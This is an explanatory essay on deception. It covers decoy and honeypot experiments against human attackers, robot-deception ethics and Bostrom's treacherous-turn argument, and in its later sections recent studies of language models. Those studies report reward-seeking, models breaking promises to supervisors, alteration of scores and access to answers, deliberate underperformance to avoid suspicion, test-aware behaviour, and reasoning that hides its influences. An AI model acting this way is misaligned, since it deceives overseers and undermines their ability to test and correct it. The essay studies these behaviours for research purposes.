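In 2001, Fred Cohen and several colleagues published an early test of how deception affects people attacking a computer network. The participants were students aged 16 to 38 who were studying computer security at a US national laboratory. Five teams, one for each weekday, attacked a small network in four-hour sessions. In the first three exercises, one team always faced deceptions, another never did, and the rest faced them at random. The researchers recorded how far each team got towards the real target and how far it went down false paths.

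In the first exercise, the deception was a copy of the target that was easier to find than the real one. Both teams that faced it broke into the copy, thought they had won and stopped. After three exercises, the researchers explained the deceptions and gave the students the source code. The teams then attacked a harder target in three weekly sessions. Both teams that faced no deception reached the fourth stage within three hours. Of the three teams that faced deception, one needed about 11 hours to get that far, and the other two gave up. Those two said they preferred to work on other projects, so the deceptions may not have been the reason.

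Teams that knew about the deceptions but faced none also suspected tricks that were not there and spent time checking for them, although they recovered fairly quickly. A team that included the experiment's designers avoided every deception, but moved so cautiously that it reached only the second stage in a session of about three hours.

These results are suggestive at best because only five teams took part. The observer sat in the same room, knew whether the deceptions were on and sometimes laughed. But the researchers deliberately assigned a more skilled team to face deceptions in every early exercise, which should have made the deceptions look less effective than they were.

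### The Tularosa study

A later experiment tested a much larger number of professionals. The participants were red teamers, whose job is to test an organisation's security by attacking it. *The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, 2019) describes the design, and *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyses how far the attackers got. The 2021 analysis covers 123 of the 139 participants.

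Each participant worked alone for a day on a separate copy of a simulated company network with 50 real machines. For about half the participants, the network also contained 50 decoys. The decoys answered scans almost as the real machines did but responded to nothing else, so every attack on a decoy failed. The researchers told some participants in each half that there might be deception on the network. They assigned everyone to the four groups at random.

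| Group | People | Successful attacks reported per person | Detected attacks on real machines through one well-known flaw, per person | People who copied valuable files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, not told | 35 | 8.4 | 3.87 | 9 |
| No decoys, told | 28 | 4.8 | 3.82 | 4 |
| Decoys, not told | 30 | 2.3 | 2.90 | 4 |
| Decoys, told | 30 | 1.9 | 0.87 | 2 |

People who faced decoys reported less than a third as many successful attacks as those who did not. (The paper also gives a combined average of 1.4 for the two groups with decoys, which does not fit the separate averages of 2.3 and 1.9.) People who faced decoys also sent about a quarter less data to real machines, and 52% of their commands that included a machine's address were aimed at a decoy. Every one of them set off a decoy alert before reporting a successful attack on a real machine.

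The evidence that decoys protected files is weaker. Six of the 60 people who faced decoys copied valuable files, compared with 13 of the 63 who did not. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055), although Ferguson-Walter and colleagues call it significant in their discussion. They also left out comparisons that showed no significant difference, so the consistent direction of the results is more persuasive than any single result.

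The decoys deceived the attackers, but they also doubled the size of the network. Fifty extra real machines with no exploitable flaws would also have slowed the attackers down, and might have frustrated them just as much. A comparison group that faced such machines would have separated the effect of false beliefs from the effect of having more machines to search.

In this study, people who had been told that there might be deception still attacked decoys, although many security engineers assumed that a deception has to stay secret to work. They touched their first decoy after about 12 minutes, compared with 21 minutes for those who had not been told, and aimed their main attack tool at an average of 3.4 decoys, compared with 1.7. Some seem to have gone looking for the deception, and one wrote of having "wasted a lot of time looking for the deception". However, only 11 of the people who had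 been told tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 of those who had not.

Ferguson-Walter and colleagues treat all of these differences as evidence that decoys work even on people who know about them. But the fall in login attempts could equally mean that the warning helped people avoid decoys. The safer conclusion is that a vague warning did not stop the decoys from working, though a detailed one might, as the researchers expect.

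A false warning on its own had no statistically significant effect on progress. Some people still believed it, and one complained that a network with no decoys was "filled with deception". Only one person correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for fakes, writing that "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot." *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021) reports that participants who believed there was deception were more likely to express confusion and self-doubt.

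The participants had one day for a job that more than half said normally takes them a week or longer, and they risked nothing if an alarm went off. A real intruder with more time and more to lose might examine each machine more carefully. The decoys were also very basic, and more sophisticated ones might have worked better.

*The Moonraker Study* (Shade, Rogers and colleagues) describes another controlled experiment, with deceptions inside the computer that participants had broken into. Some commands returned false output. Fewer people completed the task when the deceptions were on, and those who did took longer. *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, 2022) concludes from this series of studies that decoys slow down and confuse even experienced attackers. But Ferguson-Walter, a US government researcher, worked on both experiments, so neither independently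 confirms the other.

### Lies that fit together

Cheswick's list of decisions shows that a long deception is difficult because each false answer limits what the machine can plausibly do next. Neil Rowe, a computer scientist at the US Naval Postgraduate School, studied how to plan such answers in advance. *A Model of Deception during Cyber-Attacks* starts from the observation that people think of computers as totally honest, so an intruder may take a while to doubt an excuse. An operating system ordered to download a suspicious file could falsely report that the network is not working, pretend to download the file, or download it and delete it later.

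These excuses have different consequences. A system that blames the network cannot load a web page a minute later without exposing the lie. A system that pretends to download the file can still use the network, but it must account for the file when the intruder tries to open it. Rowe argued that defenders have so many options that they need a framework for choosing among them, and that the framework should also cover attackers' deceptions. *Deception in defense of computer systems from cyber-attack* (2007) presents deception as an additional layer of defence behind passwords and access controls.

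Rowe and colleagues tested deceptions on attackers by connecting honeypots to the internet. *Experiments with a Testbed* (2007) reports how attacks changed as the researchers modified their system. They also looked for cases in which attackers may have left because they thought the system could not be attacked. Frederick, Rowe and Wong likewise tried various tactics on live internet traffic. Unlike the Tularosa participants, these attackers were real, but the researchers could not ask them why they left, so a visitor who disappeared after an error message may have believed it, seen through it or lost interest.

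### When intruders suspect a decoy

As decoys become more common, intruders have more reason to suspect them. *Defending Cyberspace with Fake Honeypots* (Rowe, Custy and Duong, 2007) proposed using this suspicion to protect ordinary computers. Attackers avoid honeypots, which can expose their methods and are poor bases for attacking other machines, so making an ordinary computer look like one might scare them off. In one of the experiments, people looking for deliberate distortions in text could respond to subtle clues. Such clues can therefore help make a real machine look suspicious, but they also make it harder to pass off a decoy as real.

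If some decoys look like ordinary machines and some ordinary machines look like decoys, an intruder is less able to tell them apart by appearance. The intruder will miss real targets by avoiding everything suspicious, or set off alarms by ignoring suspicion.

*A Descriptive Model for Modelling Attacker Decision-Making in Cyber-Deception* (2025) tries to quantify this with ratings for an attacker's belief, scepticism and experience, and for the realism of the deception. For Tularosa, it sets scepticism at 0.4 for people who were not told about deception and 0.6 for those who were, and takes the warning to have made the second group less likely to engage. That interpretation fits the login attempts but not the number of decoys targeted. The model also rates the decoys' realism at 0.5 for the first group and 0.7 for the second, although both faced the same decoys. Because these ratings were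 chosen after the event, they can describe the result but do not show that the model could have predicted it.

### Where to put a decoy

Defenders can use game theory to place decoys against an intruder who knows that decoys exist. Suppose that a company has a research server worth 6 to an intruder and a sales server worth 4, and can afford one decoy, which can be a perfect copy of either. The intruder can attack only one machine and must choose a department without knowing which server has been copied. If the intruder chooses the department with the copy, there is a 50% chance of hitting the decoy and getting nothing.

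If the company always copies the research server, the intruder attacks sales and gets 4. If it always copies the sales server, the intruder attacks research and gets 6. Let p be the probability that the company copies the research server. On average, an attack on research brings the intruder 6 − 3p, and an attack on sales brings 4 − 2(1 − p). The company does best when these are equal:

6 − 3p = 2 + 2p, which gives p = 0.8.

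The intruder then gets 3.6 on average from either attack and, as with a well-judged bluff in poker, gains nothing by knowing p.

If the decoy is less convincing and the intruder recognises it half the time, an attack on whichever server was copied succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The company should then always copy the research server, but the intruder still attacks it and gains 4.5 on average. An intruder who always recognises the decoy gains the full 6.

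Cates, Kulkarni and Sreedharan (2023), in *Planning for Attacker Entrapment in Adversarial Settings*, consider an intruder who suspects nothing, which lets them replace the game with an ordinary planning problem. They also let the defender act during the attack instead of only placing decoys beforehand. In their example, a thief wants to steal a diamond from a showroom with automatic doors and thinks that the doors open at random. In fact, a hidden program chooses which door opens and tries to steer the thief into a trap. The program does not know exactly what the thief will do, so it assumes that the thief takes action a in situation s with a probability proportional to

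exp(κ × Q(s, a)),

where Q is how much the thief can expect to gain after that action and κ sets how reliably the thief picks the best one. The program then looks for the choice of doors that leaves the thief with the smallest total gain.

The program can interfere for only a limited number of steps, because an intruder who sees too many coincidences will stop attributing them to chance. If one of three doors opened at random each time, for example, the same door would open four times in a row with a probability of only 1 in 27. Cates and colleagues calculate a cautious limit from what the intruder believes about the environment. The program assumes that the intruder will do as well as possible once the limit is reached, so if it can't steer the intruder into a trap by then, it tries to leave the intruder somewhere with little to gain.

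### Honeypots for AI agents

Intruders can also be programs that choose their own actions. *Incorporating Deception into CyberBattleSim for Autonomous Defense* (2021) describes adding realistic honeypots, simple decoys and false login details to a simulator in which programs learn to attack networks by reinforcement learning. The paper suggests that decoys work on people partly because most things on a network are real, so attackers assume that the decoys are too. A program trained in a simulator lacks that experience of ordinary networks. It might run into every decoy if it trained without any, or learn to avoid them if it trained with many.

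In 2024 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risks from AI, put a honeypot on the internet to look for attacks by AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose and carry out actions. The honeypot imitated an ordinary server but also contained text that a language model was likely to act on and a conventional attack program was not. In about three months, it recorded roughly eight million attack attempts and eight possible AI agents.

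A single conventional program can make thousands of attempts, so these figures do not mean that one attacker in a million was an AI agent. The honeypot would also have missed any agent that ignored the text or recognised the server as a decoy. Some AI models can detect when they are being tested, so such a count may leave out the most capable agents.

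## Predictions and warnings made before 2018

Cristiano Castelfranchi, an Italian cognitive scientist, expected computers to deceive people as a normal part of their work. Ethicists objected to robots that only seem to care about their users. Nick Bostrom warned that AI systems might deceive their developers.

### Computers that mislead because it is useful

In *Artificial liars* (2000), Castelfranchi predicted that computers would deceive on purpose, sometimes for war or fraud and sometimes out of goodwill. The conference version, *Why Computers Will (Necessarily) Deceive Us and Each Other*, gives examples that help test whether such deception is necessary.

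A database may have to mislead users who have no right to certain information, because a refusal to answer can reveal it. Suppose a navy has 2 ships carrying weapons, 8 carrying food and 10 carrying fuel. If the database refuses to answer only when a ship carries weapons, every refusal reveals a weapons ship. Designers therefore use cover stories, such as reporting that the weapons ships carry food. A user who knows about this practice and gets the answer "food" can infer only a 2/10 probability that the ship carries weapons.

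The navy could also protect the secret honestly, by having its database refuse to discuss any ship's cargo with unauthorised users. The probability would then stay at 2/20. This protects the secret better than the cover story does, but people with harmless questions about the other 18 ships get no answers. The navy needs deception only if it wants to both keep the secret and answer those questions.

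Castelfranchi thinks a bargaining program has to hide what its owner would pay. Owners don't want a program to bid an item's full value when it could get the item for less. But the need for secrecy depends on the rules, since an honest bid is best in a second-price auction. One of the works Castelfranchi cites on this point is about the Clarke tax, a voting scheme that makes honesty each program's best strategy. In ordinary haggling, a program does need to keep its limit secret, but it can do that without saying anything false.

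Castelfranchi also thought that a personal assistant should probably deceive its user at times, to protect them from short-sighted choices. Doctors already say little about side effects for fear of discouraging patients, and health campaigns avoid stressing that a contraceptive can fail. Castelfranchi expected software to give much of this advice in future and asked whether it would be equally paternalistic, which is up to its designers.

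"Necessarily" is therefore too strong for any one system. The claim is more defensible for computers in general, because as long as programs act for people with conflicting interests, someone will build one that misleads. Honeypots had already fulfilled the prediction in that sense.

Castelfranchi treated safeguards mostly as open questions. He asked how people and programs could detect cheats, which rules would reduce the gain from lying, and how much reputation and trusted third parties could help. He also asked whether a program could understand obligations, or even feel guilty. Castelfranchi and Tan (2002) added in *The Role of Trust and Deception in Virtual Societies* that programs must be able to judge whether the people they deal with are deceiving them.

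### Arkin's request for guidelines

Wagner and Arkin warned in their 2011 paper that others could misuse their techniques for robot deception. They assumed the techniques would spread and wanted researchers and professional societies to discuss limits before that happened. In Georgia Tech's press release, Arkin asked "what, if any, regulations or guidelines" should apply.

Their own algorithm did not include such limits. Its test for when to deceive distinguished an enemy soldier from a hospital patient only through the payoffs a programmer entered.

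In *Robots that Need to Mislead*, Arkin accepted deception in war, citing Sun Tzu and Machiavelli, but worried about "leakage" of the research into civilian life. Arkin's *Ethics of Robotic Deception* (Technology and Society, 2018) contrasts Kant's view that lying is fundamentally wrong with the view that results matter, which could justify calming a disaster victim with a lie. Arkin took neither side, but warned that people might soon be unable to trust their own devices.

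According to the Technology and Society essay, researchers working on robot deception still had "absolutely no guidelines". That may have been true of military research, but a British group had written a principle about deceptive design for robots in general eight years earlier.

### Robots that seem to care

The British group met in 2010 at an event organised by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public research funder. Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, recalls that nobody had asked the group for a document, but the academics wanted something to show for their time and wrote much of it on the last day. Robohub's *An updated round up of ethical principles of robotics and AI* lists their fourth principle, which is that robots "should not be designed in a deceptive way to exploit vulnerable users" and that their machine nature should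 instead be transparent. History of Information's *Ethical principles for Designers, Builders and Users of Robots* reproduces a plainer version, in which exploitation means "evoking an emotional response or dependency".

Amanda and Noel Sharkey, computer scientists at the University of Sheffield, argued in articles from 2010 and 2011 that features that make a robot appear to have a mental life are deceptive, because robots have no minds or experiences. They developed the argument in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* (2021).

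Sharkey and Sharkey argue that a person can be deceived even if nobody intends it. One of their examples is Paro, a furry robot seal that comforts older people. Some philosophers conclude that Paro deceives nobody, because its makers did not intend anyone to mistake it for a living animal. Sharkey and Sharkey reply that some people with dementia try to feed toy dolls or give up their beds for them, although the manufacturers designed the dolls for children. In the same way, a person who believes that a robot loves them is deceived, whatever its designer intended.

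The Sharkeys do not think that all such deception is wrong. They accept evidence that robot pets can improve people's health and well-being, and judge each case by its likely effects. Their main fears are these:

- Babies left with robots for long periods may fail to form a secure attachment to a human carer.
- Relatives may visit an older person less because the robot seems to provide company.
- Children and older people may confide in a robot that passes on what they say, or buy what it recommends.
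- Adults may give a robot decisions it cannot make, such as whether a child holding scissors is starting a craft project or about to poke them into a toaster.

The evidence for the first fear is indirect, as the Sharkeys acknowledge, because nobody could ethically run the experiment. They cite children in Romanian orphanages and Harry Harlow's infant monkeys, which grew up with "mothers" made of wire or cloth. Both cases show the harm of growing up without a living carer, but they don't show that pretended affection adds to it, since a robot that made no show of affection would be no better as a parent. The pretence matters more to the other fears, which depend on people overestimating the robot.

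The fourth principle does not settle the case of Paro. The robot seal breaks the transparency rule if a patient takes it for a live animal, but it may not exploit anyone. In *Vulnerable users*, Collins (2017) questioned whether the principle correctly describes the relationship between robots and people, and the Sharkeys wanted a fuller account of what counts as deception and when it is wrong.

### The case for robots that can lie

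The philosopher Alistair Isaac and the computer scientist Will Bridewell argued in a 2017 book chapter, *White Lies and Silver Tongues*, that to work closely with people, robots need to be able to deceive. They explained to Gizmodo that people help a group get along by complimenting a colleague's haircut or feigning interest in a friend's team. They added that an employee may triple the estimated time for a job, which makes the employee look efficient and protects the supervisor's schedule from surprises.

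Isaac's strongest example is a murderer who asks a robot where the intended victim is. The robot could send the murderer the wrong way if it can lie, but otherwise it can at best stay silent. The time estimate is a weaker example, because a robot could honestly say that a job will probably take two hours but might take six.

They argue that a robot must represent what others believe and want in order to deceive well. It also needs "standing norms", such as being truthful or polite, and a way to represent "ulterior motives", which are goals that can override those norms. On their account, speech is deceptive when it breaks the norms of a conversation to serve an ulterior motive. A true but irrelevant remark can therefore deceive, and whether the deception is wrong depends on the motive.

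This account suits a robot that chooses its words, but it does not cover much of what worries the Sharkeys, such as Paro, which has no ulterior motive and whose makers wanted to help. Bridewell told Gizmodo that nobody is forced to believe a robot, because people judge what they hear by its source and content. That is a reasonable answer for an office worker, but the Sharkeys are concerned about people who may be unable to make that judgement, such as toddlers and people with dementia.

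Isaac and Bridewell think that robots will need to display emotions to communicate well with people, and Bridewell accepts that such displays would be deceptive. Banning these displays would therefore rule out many useful robots. The Sharkeys would allow the useful ones, but before selling a robot for babies or frail older people, its maker would have to show, as a drug company does, that it benefits them and does no psychological harm.

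### Pretended feelings and hidden cameras

The philosopher John Danaher tried to separate the harmless cases from the harmful ones. Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal* (2020), divides robot deception by its subject:

- *External state deception* is about the world, as when a medical robot exaggerates an illness to sell treatment.
- *Superficial state deception* suggests an ability or feeling that the robot lacks.
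- *Hidden state deception* conceals an ability that the robot has, as when it turns its eyes away but keeps filming with a concealed camera.

Danaher would judge a robot's lies about the world by the same standards as a person's. More controversially, Danaher claims that pretended feelings are usually not deception. Nobody can observe another person's feelings directly, so people judge from behaviour whether a partner loves them. If a robot behaved in every respect as though it cared, Danaher argues, people should treat its care as genuine for ethical purposes. If it showed only some of the expected behaviour, its affection would be incomplete rather than false.

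This view contradicts the Sharkeys, who think robots will be unable to feel for the foreseeable future. It is also harder to accept for a machine than for an animal, because an engineer can read the machine's program. If the program has a single rule that makes the robot whimper when someone presses a sensor, the whimper is poor evidence of pain. Danaher could reply that such a robot would soon fail a wider test of its behaviour. But a hidden camera might not affect a robot's behaviour, so finding one may require opening the machine.

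Danaher thinks hidden abilities are the most serious problem, especially in robots sold as friends or carers. A companion that secretly records its owner for a company betrays a relationship its makers encouraged, so Danaher would hold it to the duty of loyalty people expect of friends. Members of the public seem to share some of this concern, since participants in the study reported by AIhub rejected a robot's lies about its capabilities.

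### The treacherous turn

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gives the full argument for the treacherous turn, the term that Muehlhauser applied to Avida's digital organisms. Suppose that developers keep a new AI system in a closed test environment and plan to release it if it behaves well. The argument then has four steps:

1. The system has goals that its developers would reject.
2. It is intelligent enough to predict that they will change it or shut it down if they find out.
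3. While it is weak, it therefore serves its own goals best by cooperating.
4. Once nobody can stop it, it no longer has a reason to cooperate.

Such a system might also hide how capable it is, for example by failing difficult tests on purpose.

A simple calculation shows why this would undermine testing. Suppose that the developers think it equally likely that a system shares their goals or has other goals. A system that shares them always passes the test. One with other goals that does not understand its situation passes one time in ten. After a pass, the probability that the system shares the developers' goals is

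0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.91.

If a system with other goals understands the test, it always passes. The developers then learn nothing from good behaviour, so the probability stays at 0.5, as in Ward and colleagues' shutdown game.

Bostrom's argument was theoretical and depends on a system having lasting goals and expecting a later chance to act on them. One objection is that systems would probably try to deceive before they were good at it, so developers would catch the early attempts and have some warning. But if developers responded only by training away the attempts they noticed, they might be left with a system that deceives more skilfully.

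### Which worries roboticists shared

The warnings concern three kinds of deception, which differ in who is misled and in what might prevent it.

| Kind of deception | Example | Who is misled | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers choose it | A database gives a cover story | Outsiders or users | Rules that reward honesty, and guidelines for designers |
| Users invite it by treating a machine as a person | A patient believes that a robot loves them | Users, and sometimes their families | Transparent design and proof that a product is safe |
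| A system deceives its makers | An AI system cooperates until it is powerful | Developers | Checks that do not rely on good behaviour alone |

Roboticists and robot ethicists wrote at length about deception that designers choose or users invite, but said very little about systems that deceive their makers. Castelfranchi asked whether people could trust their own software agents, but the deception in the examples was useful to a designer or owner. When Gizmodo asked whether deceptive robots might lead to a malign AI, Isaac said no, reasoning that a powerful AI would be friendlier if it was well integrated into human society, and that integration would require socially useful lies. In Bostrom's scenario, the same social skill would make a hostile system harder to recognise.

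The Sharkeys discussed the Lausanne robots only to ask who was responsible for their misleading signals, which nobody had programmed. They answered that people had designed the robots' situation and the score that guided their evolution. This is a good argument about blame, but makers can be responsible for behaviour they failed to foresee. Charles Ofria, for example, was surprised by Avida's digital organisms even though he wrote the test they evolved to pass. In 2020 Danaher mentioned the treacherous turn in passing as one purpose that robot deception might serve.

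### Which warnings became rules

The British principles were never binding, but the European Union's AI Act of 2024 made similar rules law. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans systems that do such harm by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or poverty. A company can break these rules without intending the harm, which is close to the Sharkeys' emphasis on effects.

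Since August 2026 the Act has also required companies to design AI systems so that people who interact directly with them know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Users of AI must label the deepfakes they make with it. A robot companion can meet the disclosure rule and still seem to love its owner. Sharkey and Sharkey had doubted that reminding people a robot is a machine would stop them from becoming attached to it.

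The Sharkeys wanted makers of companion robots to prove in advance that their products do no psychological harm, but the Act does not require this. It also exempts systems built only for military use, so it would not cover a battlefield version of Wagner and Arkin's hiding robot. Separate rules for the most capable general-purpose AI models cover Bostrom's concern. Since August 2025 these rules have required developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a voluntary code of practice for meeting this requirement lists loss of human control as one of those risks.

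## How the early findings compare with current AI systems

Four findings from the early experiments have counterparts in research on today's large language models. Rewarding individual success can produce misleading signals, systems can come to behave differently when they are being tested, a deceiver does better when it knows its target, and observers who expect no deception are easy to fool. Some of the newer results arose from the same kind of process as the older ones, while others match only in outcome.

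### Rewarding individual success

The Lausanne robots hid food from one another when each robot's own score decided whether it reproduced, although their controllers were too simple to intend anything. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) describes a close parallel in AI auditors, which are language models that probe other models for harmful or unintended behaviour. The researchers first scored each of the auditor's investigations separately. One version of the score measured how concerning the findings looked, and another used models in which they had planted a hidden behaviour. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established.

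Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model, and included some models with nothing planted in them. The auditor now raised almost no false alarms, and its audits scored 72.7 for quality, compared with 68.0 for those by a larger model, Claude Opus 4.6. The mechanism was the same as in Lausanne, where the scoring rule also determined whether the signals were honest. The result can be explained without assuming that the auditor intended to mislead.

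A larger study tested whether reinforcement learning makes a model's behaviour depend on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers. Such dependence is hard to detect, because a model that serves its users and a model that serves its grader act alike whenever the grader rewards what users want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts in which the grader prefers, say, double quotation marks in computer code and users prefer single ones. A second copy received documents with the preferences reversed. If R₁ is how often the first copy uses double quotation marks and R₂ how often the second does, the grader's influence is

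ln [R₁ / (1 − R₁)] − ln [R₂ / (1 − R₂)].

A positive result means the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They made 36 copies of each version to cover three coding habits and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law. On average across 14 coding tests, the grader's influence grew during training, while the balance between the other parties changed comparatively little.

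The researchers also tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then finish its task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise, and the last column applies the same formula to these rates.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Grader's influence |
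|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version had broken promises about as often before it was trained on the documents, so the documents did not teach it to break them. The belief that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

Reward plays much the same role here as selection did in Lausanne, but the phrase "without intent" no longer fits. In one transcript, which the researchers chose for its clarity, the late version wrote, "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor. Let's implement." The evidence about what caused the behavior is also weaker than in Lausanne, where 20 populations evolved under each of four conditions. The o3 versions came from a single training run, with no second run under a different reward for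 comparison. On two of the four main coding tests, the rise was smaller and the evidence for it was mixed.

Højmark and colleagues came closer to a controlled comparison using two other models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tasks. For one coding habit, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The effect may be absent in some models. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect.

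Changing the reward can also encourage honesty. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward truthfulness, fairness and similar traits in realistic situations, and report improvements on most of the more than 50 benchmarks they used. The Lausanne robots likewise stayed honest when the researchers rewarded whole colonies.

*Physics of RL*, a mathematical essay on reinforcement learning, proposes that varied training explains why a language model might come to represent its grader when a robot with thirty connections did not. If training covers 100 kinds of task, a trick that works on one kind is reinforced only by that kind, while a habit of working out what the grader rewards is reinforced by all 100. The habit can therefore become dominant even if it is rare at first, although in the essay's model, a rarer habit requires more varied training. The robots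 always faced the same arena and the same scoring rule, so a fixed response was enough.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. The Lausanne researchers asked the same question about signals. The paper also predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments.

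A conflict between individual and group interests is not enough to reproduce the Lausanne result. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave five current models 77 scenarios in which several users share something limited, such as a computing budget or a group food order. They compared a single agent serving everyone with a team of agents that each served one user. With a shared computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for the single agent.

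When such teams arranged group orders and bookings, at least one agent made an unsupported claim about a person in 58% of runs with Opus 5 and 53% with Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers used Opus 5 itself to judge which claims were unsupported and did not check its judgements against human ones. They also did not show that these claims caused the worse results.

Unread messages explain more of the failures. A user's special request was nearly always sent to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had it in view in only 47 to 67% of runs. When Paliskara and colleagues repeated failed Opus 5 runs and blocked ordering until the agent had read its messages, the agent honoured the request in 73% of runs, compared with 46% of runs repeated without the block. The experiment involved no training or selection, so the agents resembled the robots only in outcome.

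### Behaving differently under test

Avida's digital organisms evolved to copy themselves slowly in a test that deleted fast copiers, and quickly everywhere else. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports a similar result with language models in four controlled environments. Some models learned to appear safe only in situations that resembled tests. Others learned to overstate their confidence, to copy text that raised automatic scores, or to alter a score they could access.

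The language models' ordinary performance sometimes stayed the same or improved while a shortcut became more common, so a developer who watched only that measure would not have noticed the shortcut. Ofria could detect the problem more easily in Avida because the organisms' speed was rising. Some of the language models' shortcuts also spread through further training or became harder to remove. The mechanism was the same in both cases, since training or selection on a flawed test produced behaviour specific to that test.

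Large models can also recognise tests that are new to them. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, using 1,000 examples from 61 datasets. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% by chance.

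A model may recognise a test without behaving differently in it, but Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that did behave differently. GPT-5.5 concluded that a conflict between its grader and its user was a test, and wrote its code the way the user preferred. Another model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

They also describe a case from Anthropic's documentation of its Claude Mythos model. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The digital organisms also underperformed to pass an inspection, but they had a fixed response to certain numbers, whereas this model reasoned about what an examiner would think. These examples match the outcome of the early finding and are closer to Bostrom's treacherous turn than Avida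 was, although none shows a model with lasting goals waiting for a chance to act.

Ofria's first remedy was to make the test's inputs resemble those the organisms normally received. For a similar reason, Højmark and colleagues taught models about the grader through training documents. If they had stated the grader's preference in the task instructions, a capable model might have recognised a test and done what it thought the examiners wanted. Awareness of graders may also weaken attempts to correct a model. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which alignment training carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders during it.

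### Knowing the mark

Wagner and Arkin's simulated hider escaped more often when it had information about what the seeker could sense. In *Deception abilities emerged in large language models* (2024), Hagendorff tested whether language models could also mislead a rival in simple stories, such as one in which the rival asks which room holds a valuable object. GPT-4 chose the misleading answer 99% of the time. When the rival expected a lie, so that a simple lie would backfire, GPT-4 chose correctly 71% of the time if prompted to reason step by step. The simulated hider never faced a suspicious rival, because Wagner and Arkin designed its algorithm for a seeker that believed every signal.

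These stories test whether a model can pick a misleading answer, but not whether that answer would deceive anyone. Persuasion experiments do measure the effect on people, although a persuasive argument may be honest. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received details about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. GPT-4 had no reliable advantage over human opponents without these details, but with them it was more persuasive in 64% of the comparisons where the two differed.

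A much larger experiment found that personal details matter less than this suggests. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. How developers trained and prompted a model affected its persuasiveness more than tailoring its arguments to the listener did. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their statements less accurate.

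Knowing about the target therefore helps language models less clearly than it helped the hider, and the two cases match only in outcome. One likely reason is that a false sound cannot deceive a seeker that cannot hear, whereas almost anyone who reads a model's argument can understand it, so an argument not tailored to the reader already reaches most people.

In the o3 results, a model's beliefs about its grader strongly affected whether it broke a promise, but the experiment did not measure whether knowing more about the supervisor would have made the deception more successful.

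### Taking stated reasoning at face value

The planning algorithms deceived their observers because the observers expected efficient movement and no tricks. People who read a language model's reasoning can make a similar mistake if they assume it shows how the model reached its answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They added hints to exam questions and, when a model switched to the answer the hint suggested, checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time.

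Højmark and colleagues found a smaller difference between reasoning and action. In their tests for reward-seeking, two versions of o3 wrote about graders in 30 to 32% of transcripts but took a final action aimed at the grader in 39 to 42%. The models must therefore have taken such an action without writing about graders in at least 7% of transcripts.

Unlike the observers in the planning studies, researchers can also look inside a model. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the instructions nor the written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. This is better evidence that the representation affected behaviour than its presence alone.

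Models' written reasoning can also become hard to read, drifting into odd or seemingly nonsensical language. Koller (2026) studied the causes of this drift in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* and proved that reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers sets no limit to it, while training on example texts does. In experiments, the drift appeared when a model had to learn reasoning that its original version could not produce. Facebook's negotiating programs had drifted from English in a similar way, and the researchers corrected this partly by retraining them on human conversations. Koller also proved that limiting the drift limits the reward a model can expect, so limiting it may make the model less capable.

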